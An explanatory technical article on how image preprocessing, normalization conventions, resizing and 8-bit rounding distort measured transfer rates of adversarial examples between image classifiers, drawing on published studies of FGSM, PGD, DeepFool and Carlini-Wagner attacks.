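# How preprocessing, resolution and rounding differences distort measured adversarial transfer

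## How an image reaches a classifier and where two pipelines can differ

An image classifier is a program, in current practice a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named adversarial examples and reported that an image made to fool one network often fools a second network with different layers or different training data. Researchers call this transfer. It lets an attacker who cannot inspect a system compute the perturbation on a network of their own, the surrogate, and then send the finished image to the network under attack, the victim. The transfer rate is the share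 of such images that fool the victim.

Szegedy and colleagues made the first measurements of transfer on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Adversarial examples that always fooled a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while random noise of a larger size never fooled it. Unlike in later measurements, every network read the same 784 pixels on the same scale from 0 to 1, so the drop from 100% to 20.3% comes from differences between the networks.

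Classifiers of ordinary photographs rarely share the same input pipeline, which is the decoding, resizing, cropping and normalization applied to an image file before it reaches the network. When the surrogate's pipeline differs from the victim's, the victim receives a different perturbation from the one the attacker computed, so the transfer rate depends on both pipelines as well as both networks.

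### Attacks that spend a budget and attacks that stop at the boundary

How much a pipeline can spoil depends partly on how the attacker made the perturbation. One family of attacks works with a budget, written epsilon: the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel, here in grey levels, the steps of the 0 to 255 scale of an 8-bit pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering the value would increase the network's error, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

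x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and J the loss, which training reduces. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, turned this into an iterative attack that moves each pixel by one grey level at a time, recomputes the gradient and clips the result so that no pixel changes by more than the budget. They used enough steps for the perturbation to reach the edge of the budget, which meant 20 steps for a budget of 16. Both versions are fixed-budget attacks that do not stop when the label flips.

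Minimal-norm attacks look instead for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted label changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the network near the image by a linear function, takes the shortest step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Because this procedure tends to land on the boundary itself, the final perturbation is lengthened by 2% to cross it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty that falls to zero once the attacker's chosen class has the highest score, and searches for the smallest weight that still succeeds. A separate setting can require a safety margin beyond the boundary, but Carlini and Wagner leave it at zero in their standard attacks.

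The two families of attack produce perturbations of very different sizes. On GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average DeepFool perturbation of 0.19% of the image's length as a vector. FGSM, with its budget just large enough to fool 90% of images, came to 4.7%, about 25 times as much. When a perturbation barely crosses the decision boundary, any step that shifts the pixel values slightly can return the image to its correct label. A fixed-budget perturbation usually crosses the boundary of the network it was made on by some margin, but that margin may be gone on a victim network, whose boundary lies somewhere else.

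### From file to network

When a classifier is given a colour JPEG of 500 by 375 pixels, for example, the decoder first turns the file into 562,500 whole numbers from 0 to 255, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A resizer then shrinks the image to 341 by 256 pixels, so that its shorter side measures 256. It computes the new pixels by an interpolation rule such as bilinear, which makes each new value a weighted average of neighbouring old ones. A crop keeps the central square of 224 by 224 pixels and discards about 43% of the resized image. The program then divides the values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1, and normalizes them by shifting and stretching each colour channel to the range on which the network trained. The network receives an array of 150,528 real numbers.

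That is the usual route into ResNet-50, a convolutional network that serves as surrogate or victim in much of the transfer literature. Inception-v3, another frequent choice, takes a larger input. The table compares the two. For ResNet-50, the resize and crop follow *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), and the normalization comes from the documentation of PyTorch, a deep-learning library. For Inception-v3, the input size comes from Carlini and Wagner, and the normalization is the one used in Keras, another deep-learning library, as Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) record it in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*.

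| Step | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Resize and crop | resize to 256, keep the central 224 × 224 | bring to 299 × 299; the route varies by implementation |
| Numbers entering the network | 150,528 | 268,203 |
| Normalization | scale to 0–1, subtract a channel mean, divide by a channel standard deviation | scale to the range −1 to 1 |
| A red value of 128 becomes | 0.074 | 0.004 |

Models with the same architecture can have different preprocessing pipelines. PyTorch's documentation says there is no standard way to preprocess an image and that the correct way can vary between model families, variants and even versions of the weights. PyTorch's newer ResNet-50 weights come with preprocessing that resizes images to 232 pixels, while Li and colleagues resize to 256. Bu and colleagues found that two code bases normalize inputs to Inception-v3 differently.

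In benchmark experiments, the attacker usually perturbs an image that already has the surrogate's input size, and the victim's pipeline then processes it again. If the image is 224 by 224 and the victim is a ResNet-50 with the pipeline in the table, the resizer enlarges the image to 256 by 256 and the crop keeps the central 224 by 224, which covers only the central 196 by 196 of the attacker's pixels. About 23% of the perturbed area never reaches the network, and the rest arrives enlarged by a seventh, with every value recomputed by interpolation. With a resize to 232, about 7% of the area is lost. This happens even if the surrogate and victim have identical weights.

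### What the measured rate contains

The measured transfer rate is a probability over test images, which an experiment estimates by counting:

R = Pr[ f_v( P_v( Q(x + d) ) ) ≠ y ]

From the inside out, x is the original image and d is the perturbation. Q saves the result as an image file, which converts the values to whole grey levels and may compress them. P_v is the victim's input pipeline, f_v is the victim's network, and y is the true label. Bu and colleagues similarly write a classifier as a normalizer followed by a network, and point out that almost all attacks target the network, while a real system consists of both. P_v extends their normalizer to include everything between the file and the network.

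Of these symbols, only f_v describes the victim model itself. Q and P_v belong to the pipeline. The perturbation d depends on both the surrogate's network and its preprocessing, because the attacker computes d from gradients of f_s(P_s(x)). If the rate R changes when someone swaps the victim, the change may come from f_v or P_v, and R alone is not enough to determine which.

A matched test removes the ambiguity by giving the victim the image exactly as the surrogate received it, so P_s(x + d) replaces P_v(Q(x + d)). In practice, normalization has to be an exception, because a network works properly only on the scale it was trained for. A sensible match therefore gives both networks the same grid of pixels and lets each apply its own normalization. Input size is harder to match well. Many convolutional networks accept images of various sizes, but matching can mean running one at a size it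 doesn't normally use, as when Inception-v3 processes a 224-pixel image instead of its usual 299.

Pipeline loss is the fall in attack success that a change of input pipeline causes while the network's weights stay fixed. For any network f it is

L = Pr[ f(P_s(x + d)) ≠ y ] − Pr[ f(P_v(Q(x + d))) ≠ y ]

Suppose an attack fools its surrogate on every image, fools a victim on 45% of images in a matched test, and fools the same victim on 30% when the images go through its normal pipeline. Differences between the networks then account for 55 points and pipeline loss for 15. If a paper reported only the 100% and 30% figures, its readers would attribute all 70 points to the networks. Pipeline loss can also vary with f. If the attack fools the surrogate by a wide margin, a pipeline change that lowers its success rate on the victim by 15 points may not lower its success rate on the surrogate at all.

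The idea has a precedent in the "destruction rate" of Kurakin and colleagues. Among images that a network classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, this is the share that the network gets right again after a transformation. It can differ from the pipeline loss because it ignores images that begin to fool the network only after the transformation. Suppose 90 of 100 adversarial images fool a network. If 30 of those stop working after a resize and 4 that had failed begin to work, the destruction rate is 33% and the pipeline loss is 26 points.

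### Confound or realistic condition

Whether a pipeline difference undermines a measurement depends on the claim the measurement is meant to support. Some claims are about similarity between models, such as that two architectures share weaknesses, or that one kind of network makes a better surrogate because it has learned more general features. A pipeline difference confounds these claims because it changes the transfer rate for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned.

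Resizing may account for part of the transfer gap reported in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026). With a budget of 16 grey levels, iterative FGSM on ResNet-50 fools ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images and Inception-v3 on 17.7%. The benchmark shrinks all its images from 299 to 224 pixels, which suits ResNet-50 but is smaller than Inception-v3's usual input. Inception-v3 must therefore process either smaller images than usual or enlarged ones, and an unknown part of the 82-point gap could come from that rather than from differences between the two networks. Resizing is less likely to distort a ranking of attacks against one victim than a comparison across victims, but it still could, since some attacks may survive resizing better than others.

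Other claims are about a deployed system, where the pipeline is part of the threat model. Kurakin and colleagues observed that earlier work had assumed an attacker who can feed data straight into the classifier. They printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs. They wanted to know whether the attack works on the camera and the network together, so the test had to include the camera. Li and colleagues reason similarly about classifiers that read image files. Their attacker knows the victim's training data but not its architecture, weights or preprocessing, and they run each victim with the preprocessing of its official implementation.

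They also found that earlier papers had often fed adversarial images directly to the victim or had only resized them to its input size, and they measured the effect of skipping the rest of the preprocessing. For iterative FGSM on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8 grey levels, the victims' average accuracy was 86.16% without their preprocessing and 87.79% with it. Every victim had classified the clean versions of these images correctly, so the transfer rates were about 13.8% and 12.2%. The drop is only 1.6 points, but it is roughly an eighth of the attack's successes. Li and colleagues conclude that skipping the preprocessing overstates how vulnerable the models are. That is fair for a deployed service, but someone comparing architectures could instead conclude that preprocessing makes the networks look less alike than they are.

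### How a rate can come out too high

Leaving out a step that the real system performs is the most direct way to inflate a measured transfer rate. For example, a test that skips the rounding step Q gives the victim model fractional pixel values that no 8-bit image file can hold, so it may count successes that disappear when the attacker saves the image.

The victim's ordinary errors also inflate R, because the formula counts every wrong label, whatever caused it. According to PyTorch's documentation, the wrong preprocessing may lower a model's accuracy. If a victim misclassifies 30% of clean images under a mismatched pipeline, a perturbation that does nothing will show a "transfer rate" of about 30%.

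Results for one of the victims in Wang and colleagues' benchmark suggest how large such a floor can be. Single-step FGSM, iterative FGSM and a variant with momentum fool ResNet-50 on 49.2%, 99.6% and 99.9% of images. On a network trained on adversarial examples as a defence, they fool 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%. Because these scores barely change between such different attacks, they probably consist mostly of images the network would have got wrong anyway. The cause is more likely the network than its pipeline, but an unsuitable pipeline would raise the floor in the same way.

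Counting only images that the victim classifies correctly when clean removes the floor, provided the clean check uses the same pipeline as the attack test. Otherwise, some clean errors still count as attack successes. This could also affect the 1.6-point difference in Li and colleagues' comparison. A victim may classify an image correctly after the official resize and crop but misclassify it when it is fed in directly, even without a perturbation. Any such image would raise the 13.8% figure and make the effect of preprocessing on the attack look larger than it was.

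## Normalization and the units of the perturbation budget

Normalization multiplies each pixel value by one constant and adds another. Unlike resizing or JPEG compression, it loses no information, because anyone who knows the constants can reverse it. A surrogate and a victim can therefore normalize differently without any pipeline loss, as long as both start from the same pixels and each applies its own constants. But most attacks work on normalized values, where the size of the budget and the limits of a valid pixel both depend on the constants. If the experimenter's code gets either one wrong, the measured transfer rate changes.

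### The conventions in use

In the table, i is a pixel's whole-number value from 0 to 255. The formulas follow a survey of conventions by Bu and colleagues, and the constants for the last two rows come from the Keras source code. The last two columns show what a budget of 16 grey levels becomes under each formula, and how many grey levels an attacker gets by entering 0.0627, which is 16 grey levels on the 0 to 1 scale.

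| Formula | Range | Where it occurs | 16 grey levels become | 0.0627 amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i/255 | 0 to 1 | MNIST classifiers | 0.0627 | 16 grey levels |
| i/255 − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | Inception-v3 in the code of ZOO, an attack that queries its victim | 0.0627 | 16 grey levels |
| 2i/255 − 1 | −1 to 1 | Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2 in Keras | 0.1255 | 8 grey levels |
| i − m | about −124 to 151 | ResNet and VGG in Keras | 16 | 0.06 grey levels |
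| (i/255 − m)/s | about −2.1 to 2.6 | ResNet in PyTorch, DenseNet | 0.27 to 0.28 | about 3.6 grey levels |

Here m is the average of a colour channel over the training images and s is its standard deviation. In the fourth row, m is 123.68 for red, 116.779 for green and 103.939 for blue. The fifth row starts from the 0 to 1 scale, so m is 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and s is 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. These are ImageNet values. A model trained on another dataset may have different ones, which would change the conversions in the last row.

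When preprocessed for ResNet-50, a red value of 128 becomes 0.074 in PyTorch and 4.32 in Keras. According to Keras' *ResNet models* page, the Keras version also takes its channels in blue, green, red order instead of the usual red, green, blue. For MobileNetV2, a small network in the same library, users must scale the inputs to between −1 and 1 themselves (Keras, 2024).

Some newer models normalize their inputs internally. EfficientNetV2 in Keras takes values from 0 to 255 by default and rescales them in a built-in layer. If the user switches that layer off, the inputs must already be scaled to between −1 and 1. According to Keras' *EfficientNetV2 models* page, the version in KerasCV, a companion library, has an optional first layer that divides by 255 instead. ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, also takes values from 0 to 255 in Keras and normalizes them internally.

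### Converting the budget

A normalizer that maps i to a·i + b scales a change of ε grey levels to a·ε, because the offset b cancels. On the −1 to 1 scale, a is 2/255, so 16 grey levels become 32/255, or 0.1255. In the standardized units of the table's last row, a is 1/(255·s), which differs slightly between channels, so 16 grey levels become 0.274 in red, 0.280 in green and 0.279 in blue.

Since a is positive in all five conventions, the gradient has the same sign in normalized units as in grey levels. FGSM and its plain iterative form use only that sign, so they produce the same image in either unit, provided the attacker converts the budget, the step size and the valid pixel range.

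Papers often write the budget as 16/255. An attacker who applies that number on the −1 to 1 scale can change each pixel by only 8 grey levels instead of 16. The same mistake reduces the limit to about 3.6 grey levels in standardized units and to 0.06 in the Keras ResNet, a change so small that rounding to 8 bits removes it. Entering 16 as a raw number on the −1 to 1 scale has the opposite effect. It allows a change of 2,040 grey levels, eight times the full range of a pixel, so the budget no longer limits the attack.

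*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that researchers used to test transfer attacks at 16/255 but have moved to 8/255 and even 4/255, because 16/255 had become relatively easy for strong attacks. Accidentally halving a 16/255 budget therefore produces the harder 8/255 test, and the error with standardized units produces a test harder than 4/255. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, all the transfer attacks tested became clearly more successful as the budget grew, so a budget set too low by mistake should understate transfer and one set too high should overstate it.

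The step size needs the same conversion. Wang and colleagues run ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255. If someone moves this attack to the −1 to 1 scale and converts the budget but not the step, each step covers 0.8 grey levels and ten steps reach 8, half the intended budget. A check that no pixel exceeds the budget would not catch this error.

A budget that is a round number on the 0 to 1 scale may also fall between grey levels. For example, 0.3 is 76.5 grey levels, and Bu and colleagues replaced it with 76/255 when they tuned FGSM in their tests of 20 attack tools.

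### A measured case

Published measurements of how such mistakes affect transfer seem to be rare. The clearest comes from a preprint, *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (Lindqvist, 2021). Lindqvist attacked the Keras versions of Inception-v3, VGG19 and ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like iterative FGSM and was run for seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. That budget is sensible for VGG19 and ResNet-50, which take values in grey levels, but Inception-v3 takes values from −1 to 1, so 8 is four times its full range. Lindqvist saw that the resulting images were pure noise and reran the attack on Inception-v3 with a budget of 8/127.5, or 0.063.

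| Surrogate | Budget as entered | Budget in grey levels | Transfer to Inception-v3 | Transfer to VGG19 | Transfer to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 8 | 1,020 (no real limit) | – | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-v3 | 8/127.5 | 8 | – | 19% | 14% |
| VGG19 | 8 | 8 | 34% | – | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 8 | 36% | 42% | – |

Inception-v3 has the lowest rates of the three surrogates when all have the same budget in grey levels, but it would look like a perfect surrogate in a paper that entered 8 for each and reported only the rates. Lindqvist's targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, showed the same effect. With a raw budget of 16, images made on Inception-v3 fooled both other networks every time. With 16/127.5, they fooled VGG19 18% of the time and ResNet-50 17% of the time.

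Even the 19% and 14% probably overstate transfer. Lindqvist kept only images that the surrogate classified correctly when clean, but did not check this for the victims, so errors they would have made anyway could count as transfer. A minimal-norm Carlini-Wagner attack on Inception-v3 scored 17% and 12%, although its largest pixel change was only about a third as big. The two attacks would be unlikely to score so similarly unless the victims' ordinary errors made up a good part of both results.

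Units can also mislead a reader who compares perturbation sizes. In the same Carlini-Wagner attack, the largest pixel change averaged 0.02 on Inception-v3, 2.22 on VGG19 and 1.68 on ResNet-50. These changes are similar in size, because 0.02 on Inception-v3's scale is roughly 2.5 grey levels, but the raw figures make the Inception-v3 change look about a hundred times smaller than the others.

### Clipping to the wrong range

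After a step, an attack usually clips the image to the range of valid pixel values. The limits are −1 and 1 for images scaled to that range, but in the Keras ResNet they are −103.939 and 151.061 for blue, with other limits for green and red. If the code assumes 0 to 1 instead, clipping changes most of the image regardless of the gradient.

Lindqvist ran into this with a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the largest pixel change. The implementation, from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, calculated the clipping range itself instead of taking it from the user, and apparently used 0 to 1. On ResNet-50, an average of 149,604 of the 150,528 values in an image were exactly 0, which represents the average colour, so the images were practically blank. On Inception-v3, about two thirds of the values were 0. These images "transferred" to the other networks at rates of 97% to 100%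 because the clipping had left nothing to recognize.

The same mistake is harder to notice when the code enforces a perturbation budget after clipping. If the code clips to 0 to 1 and then enforces a budget of 0.063, the clip raises a dark pixel at −0.6 on the −1 to 1 scale to at least 0, and the budget pulls it back to −0.537. Every pixel well below zero therefore rises by the full budget, regardless of the gradient. The image looks normal and no pixel exceeds the budget, but much of the perturbation only lightens the dark areas.

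Lindqvist's other runs fit this pattern. In the PGD attack on Inception-v3 with the corrected budget, the lowest value in the first colour channel rose on average from −0.979 to −0.916, which is the whole budget. On VGG19 and ResNet-50, positive values fell and negative values rose by the full budget. In a test with single-step FGSM and a budget of 160, no pixel on those two networks moved by more than 151.061, exactly the distance from the brightest blue value to 0. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 explains that ceiling better than the networks' preprocessing, to which Lindqvist attributes it, because with the right limits the brightest blue pixel could have fallen by the full 160 and stayed valid.

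If that reading is correct, the attacks on VGG19 and ResNet-50 did little more than reduce contrast by 8 grey levels at each end, and the ranking of the three surrogates means little. The fall from 100% to between 14% and 19% is more reliable, because the 100% figure comes from images of noise.

### Giving the victim the wrong input

Even a correctly implemented attack can give wrong transfer results if the victim model receives values in another model's convention. This can easily happen in Keras. Its source code shows that the general preprocessing function subtracts the channel means by default and may overwrite the array it receives. If someone scales a batch of images to −1 to 1 for Inception-v3 and then passes the same array through the function for ResNet-50, all blue values end up between −104.9 and −102.9. True black is −103.9, so ResNet-50 receives an almost black picture. EfficientNetV2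 rescales its own inputs, so scaling images to −1 to 1 beforehand has much the same effect.

Mild preprocessing mistakes are more dangerous than ones that make the victim fail on everything, which an experimenter would probably notice. An image in standardized units, given to a network that expects −1 to 1, has about 2.2 times the proper contrast but is still recognizable. Swapping red and blue keeps every shape intact but applies the red part of the perturbation to the blue channel. If the program subtracts the means before swapping the channels, a neutral grey pixel also shifts by almost 20 grey levels, more than a whole budget of 16, in opposite directions in the two channels.

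Errors of this kind lower the victim's clean accuracy, so a success rate that counts every wrong label, like that of Wang and colleagues, includes mistakes the attack did not cause. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) reports two measures that are less affected, both for a single perturbation added to every image. The fooling rate counts images whose predicted label changes, and the success rate counts only images that the network classified correctly when clean. For EfficientNet-B0, the rates were 37.1% and 29.7%. If the clean images go through the same faulty step, an empty perturbation scores zero on both measures, but neither corrects for the network being easier to fool because its inputs are unusual.

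Neither Lindqvist nor Wang and colleagues measured how much a wrong normalization or a channel swap lowers clean accuracy. The arithmetic shows which mistakes are severe, but it is unknown how often the mild ones have inflated published transfer rates.

### Borrowing the victim's normalizer

In a black-box attack, the attacker can send images to the victim model and read its answers but cannot see its internals. Bu and colleagues argue that those internals include the normalizer. A deployed classifier accepts whole-number images and converts them itself, so an attacker who calls its normalizer is using something an outsider doesn't have. By this standard, they reclassify ZOO, AutoZOOM, GenAttack and SafeCV, which were all presented as black-box attacks, as grey-box, meaning that the attacker has partial knowledge of the target.

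Their argument depends on the normalizer being hard to guess. They think it is, because conventions vary and the constants may depend on the training data, and in 2019 they knew of no work on inferring a classifier's normalizer from outside. This seems a weak barrier for a well-known ImageNet model, since the constants are public and an attacker could try the handful in common use. It is a stronger barrier for a private service trained on its own images. But even an attacker who guesses the constants gains something by writing directly into the victim's normalized values, because those values are not rounded to whole grey levels.

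A transfer attacker does not need the victim's normalizer, because the attacker only submits an image file. A benchmark that converts the surrogate's output directly into the victim's units, without saving an image file, gives the attacker access that a real attacker would not have. It is safer to build each normalizer into its model as the first layer, as Keras does for EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt. Every model then accepts values from 0 to 255, and the budget, step size and clipping limits stay in grey levels.

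## Rounding to 8-bit pixels

An attack computes with floating-point numbers and may end with a pixel value such as 131.37. Saving the image as an 8-bit file replaces this with a whole number, usually 131. Many attack programs skip this step (part of Q in the transfer rate formula) and test the floating-point array directly.

Saving an adversarial image with 8-bit pixels does not change it if the original has whole pixel values and the attack moves them only by whole grey levels, as single-step FGSM does with a budget of 8. But if the program resizes the photograph in floating-point arithmetic and does not round the result before perturbing it, even the clean image has fractional values, so saving changes the adversarial image.

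### Rounding, truncation and the budget

Rounding moves a value to the nearest whole number, so the error is at most half a grey level. Truncation drops the fraction, which can lower a value by almost a full grey level and never raises it. Programmers can easily truncate by accident, because many programming tools do so when they convert floating-point numbers to integers. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) reports that attacks that convert their output to whole values typically truncate it.

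Truncation can weaken even an attack that changes pixels by whole grey levels. Floating-point arithmetic may store 136 as 135.99999. Rounding restores 136, but truncation gives 135, so an intended change of 8 grey levels becomes 7.

Both rounding and truncation can push a pixel past a budget that falls between grey levels, such as 0.3 × 255 = 76.5. Raising a pixel from 100 by the full budget gives 176.5, which a program that rounds halves upwards stores as 177, a change of 77. Truncation stores 176, which is within the budget. But if the attack lowers the pixel from 100 to 23.5, truncation stores 23, again a change of 77.

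This barely affects success at such a large budget. On 10,000 MNIST images, Bu and colleagues found that converting pixels to whole values lowered FGSM's success rate from 98.61% to 98.58%. With a budget of 76/255, the conversion caused no loss, and the success rate was 98.55%. But a strict check of the saved files could reject images made with the first budget.

### The size of the error

If the fractional parts of the pixel values are spread evenly, the rounding error e of a single value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2. Its average is zero and its variance is

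Var(e) = ∫ e² de (from −1/2 to 1/2) = 1/12

which corresponds to a typical error of 0.29 grey levels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. The L2 norm, or length, of the whole error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so on average

‖e‖² = n/12 = 12,544, and ‖e‖ ≈ 112 grey levels.

For Inception-v3's 299-pixel images, the same formula gives a length of about 150 grey levels. Truncation errors lie between −1 and 0 and have a mean square of 1/3, so truncating the smaller image gives an error of length 224 grey levels, twice that from rounding. Most of this error is a uniform darkening by half a grey level.

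A perturbation that changes every value by 8 grey levels has a length of 8 × √150,528, or about 3,100, so the rounding error is less than 4% as long. The rounding error is much larger relative to the perturbations from minimal-norm attacks. With fractional values allowed, the two strongest attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran on Inception-v3 produced perturbations with average lengths of only 41 and 71 grey levels, both less than half of the 150 that the formula gives for the rounding error.

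The formula no longer holds for perturbations this small, because the fractional parts of the pixel values are not spread evenly. The original values are whole numbers, so rounding undoes any change of less than half a grey level. For example, rounding completely removes a change of 0.4 grey levels in every value of a 224×224 RGB image, even though that change has an L2 norm of 155 grey levels.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how rounding affects a perturbation of length ρ in a random direction between these extremes. On a 299-pixel image, rounding removes almost all of the perturbation when ρ is below about 25 grey levels. When ρ is large, the length after rounding approaches √(ρ² + n/12), so rounding makes the perturbation slightly longer. The same calculation applies to each step of an iterative attack that rounds after every step. If a step is too small, rounding cancels it and the iteration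 is wasted.

### How many attacks fail after conversion

Bu and colleagues first analysed 35 published methods on paper. Of these, 25 search for adversarial examples and 10 are verification methods, which try to establish whether any exist within a given budget. Only iterative FGSM defined its search in whole grey levels. Another five methods accounted for the problem in some way. The remaining 29 did not, and 23 of them had no setting that would let the user avoid it directly.

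They then ran 20 open-source tools with default settings and counted successes before and after converting the pixel values to integers. They ran twelve of the tools on ImageNet, mostly on 100 photographs that four standard networks all classified correctly. The last five tools in the table are black-box attacks that query the network.

| Attack | Network attacked | Goal | Success before | Success after |
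|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | Inception-v3 | chosen class | 100% | 100% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | Inception-v3 | chosen class | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | VGG19 | chosen class | 96% | 96% |
| L-BFGS | Inception-v3 | chosen class | 100% | 77% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 version | Inception-v3 | chosen class | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34 | any wrong class | 100% | 23% |
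| DeepXplore | ResNet-50, VGG16 and VGG19 | any wrong class | 65% | 28% |
| GenAttack | Inception-v3 | chosen class | 100% | 91% |
| NES-PGD | Inception-v3 | chosen class | 100% | 53% |
| DBA | VGG19 | chosen class | 100% | 28% |
| Bandits | Inception-v3 | any wrong class | 94% | 11% |
| ZOO | Inception-v3 | chosen class | 58% | 6% |

The other eight tools ran on MNIST. The success rates of two verification tools fell sharply, Planet's from 100% to 46% and MIPVerify's from 42% to 0%. FGSM, DeepPoly and DeepGo lost a percentage point or less, and DeepConcolic, DLV and SafeCV lost nothing. Across both datasets, 14 of the 20 tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half.

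The Carlini-Wagner result is expected, because the attack makes small changes and leaves no margin to absorb their loss. Bu and colleagues report a mean squared change of 1.51 × 10⁻⁶ for this attack, apparently on the 0 to 1 scale, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.31 grey levels. If the changes followed a bell curve, about nine in ten would be smaller than half a grey level, and rounding would erase them.

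The name of an attack does not always show whether it stops at the boundary. Foolbox, an attack library, by default followed iterative FGSM and its momentum form with a binary search between the clean and adversarial images for the point where the label changes. When Bu and colleagues ran these versions with the search on, the share of successes lost in conversion rose from 0% to 90%. A paper that reports using iterative FGSM may therefore have used a very robust or very fragile version of the attack.

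Rounding alone may not explain every row of the table. When Bu and colleagues gave Bandits a budget of 10 grey levels and steps of 1, its success still fell from 92% to 11%, although it changed a typical value by about 9 grey levels. Small random errors should push an image just past the decision boundary further across about as often as they push it back, so roughly half of these images should still fool the model. NES-PGD's 53% is consistent with that, but Bandits' 11% is much too low.

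DeepFool's result is also odd, because lengthening its perturbation to twice the computed step, instead of the usual 1.02 times, raised the final rate only from 23% to 24%. The longer perturbation should have moved most images well past the boundary. Bu and colleagues used each tool's own code to convert images to whole-number pixel values. Some of that code may truncate or otherwise distort the values, which would make the measured losses larger than correct rounding would.

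### Carlini and Wagner's "slight" degradation

Carlini and Wagner wrote that the effect of rounding cannot be ignored for perturbations as small as theirs, so these results may not contradict their remark in the same passage that rounding "will slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example". They contrast their attacks with FGSM at a budget of 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, where rounding rarely changes the outcome.

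If rounding makes the attack fail, Carlini and Wagner's method uses a greedy search to change one pixel value at a time, always to another whole number, until the attack works again. They report that this search never failed and that all their published success rates are for valid, rounded images. The 10% in the table is for the attack without this repair.

Bu and colleagues obtained a version with the greedy search from Carlini, but it worked only on MNIST. On that dataset, the search raised the success rate after rounding from 22.89% to 99.67% while barely enlarging the perturbation. The original paper's success rates can therefore be right even if running the attack without the search and saving the results as 8-bit images gives far lower rates.

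### Paying in distance instead of success

Zhang and colleagues instead measured how rounding affects the length of the perturbation an attack needs. They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming for any wrong class. They published one set of results for valid 8-bit images and another for attacks that could use fractional pixel values. The table converts their distances to grey levels. Its last two columns give the share of images that each attack fooled with a perturbation no longer than 255 grey levels.

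| Attack, about 100 gradient steps | Mean length, fractional | Mean length, rounded | Fooled within 255, fractional | Fooled within 255, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 1,140 | 1,250 | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, L2 version | 283 | 472 | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 349 | 434 | 23% | 0% |
| DDN | 71 | 110 | 99% | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 41 | 71 | 100% | 100% |

With no limit on perturbation length, all five attacks still fooled the network on every image after rounding. Bu and colleagues found a rate of only 10% for Carlini-Wagner, but they used the attack differently. Zhang and colleagues accepted any wrong class and allowed only 100 gradient steps, fewer than the attack usually needs to perform best. Their perturbations averaged 349 grey levels in length before rounding, compared with about 162 in the other study. An attack that has not finished shrinking its perturbation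 probably has more margin to survive rounding than a better-optimized one.

The comparison is less direct for attacks with a fixed budget, because Zhang and colleagues ran these at several budgets and kept the smallest perturbation that worked for each image. If rounding makes that perturbation fail, the attack has to use the next budget tested, which may be much larger. This may explain why the average for single-step FGSM tripled from 770 to 2,341 grey levels, when the formula predicts an increase of only about 15.

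### Attacks that produce whole-number images

The simplest remedy is to choose a budget and step size in whole grey levels. This has no drawback for FGSM, but it can have serious ones for query attacks. When Bu and colleagues fixed NES-PGD's step at one grey level and its budget at 10, conversion lowered its success rate only from 74% to 73%. But the attack needed about 215,000 queries per image instead of 12,000, and before conversion it succeeded less often than with its default settings, which reached 100%.

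Another remedy is to round during the attack, so that later steps can correct the errors it introduces. DDN (decoupling direction and norm) rounds after every step. It shortens the perturbation slightly when the image fools the network and lengthens it when the image does not. Zhang and colleagues' boundary projection attack first crosses the decision boundary and then moves along it to find a shorter perturbation. With 100 steps, rounding only at the end gave an average perturbation length of 365 grey levels. Rounding at every step reduced this to 82, and adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding reduced it to 71.

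An attacker can also repair an image after the attack, as in Carlini and Wagner's greedy search. Bonnet, Furon and Bas argue in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (2020) that adversarial perturbations are so fragile that plain rounding can destroy them, and propose a way to convert them to whole values that keeps the image adversarial. They describe a method of this kind in detail in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020).

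In its basic form, their program considers the two whole numbers on either side of each fractional value. It gives each candidate a penalty based on how easily a detector would notice the change from the original pixel, since the researchers also wanted to hide the attack. It also uses the gradient to estimate how much each candidate helps to keep the wrong label. It then picks the candidate with the best combination of the two, using a weight λ to set the importance of the label. A binary search looks for the smallest λ at which the network still misclassifies the finished image.

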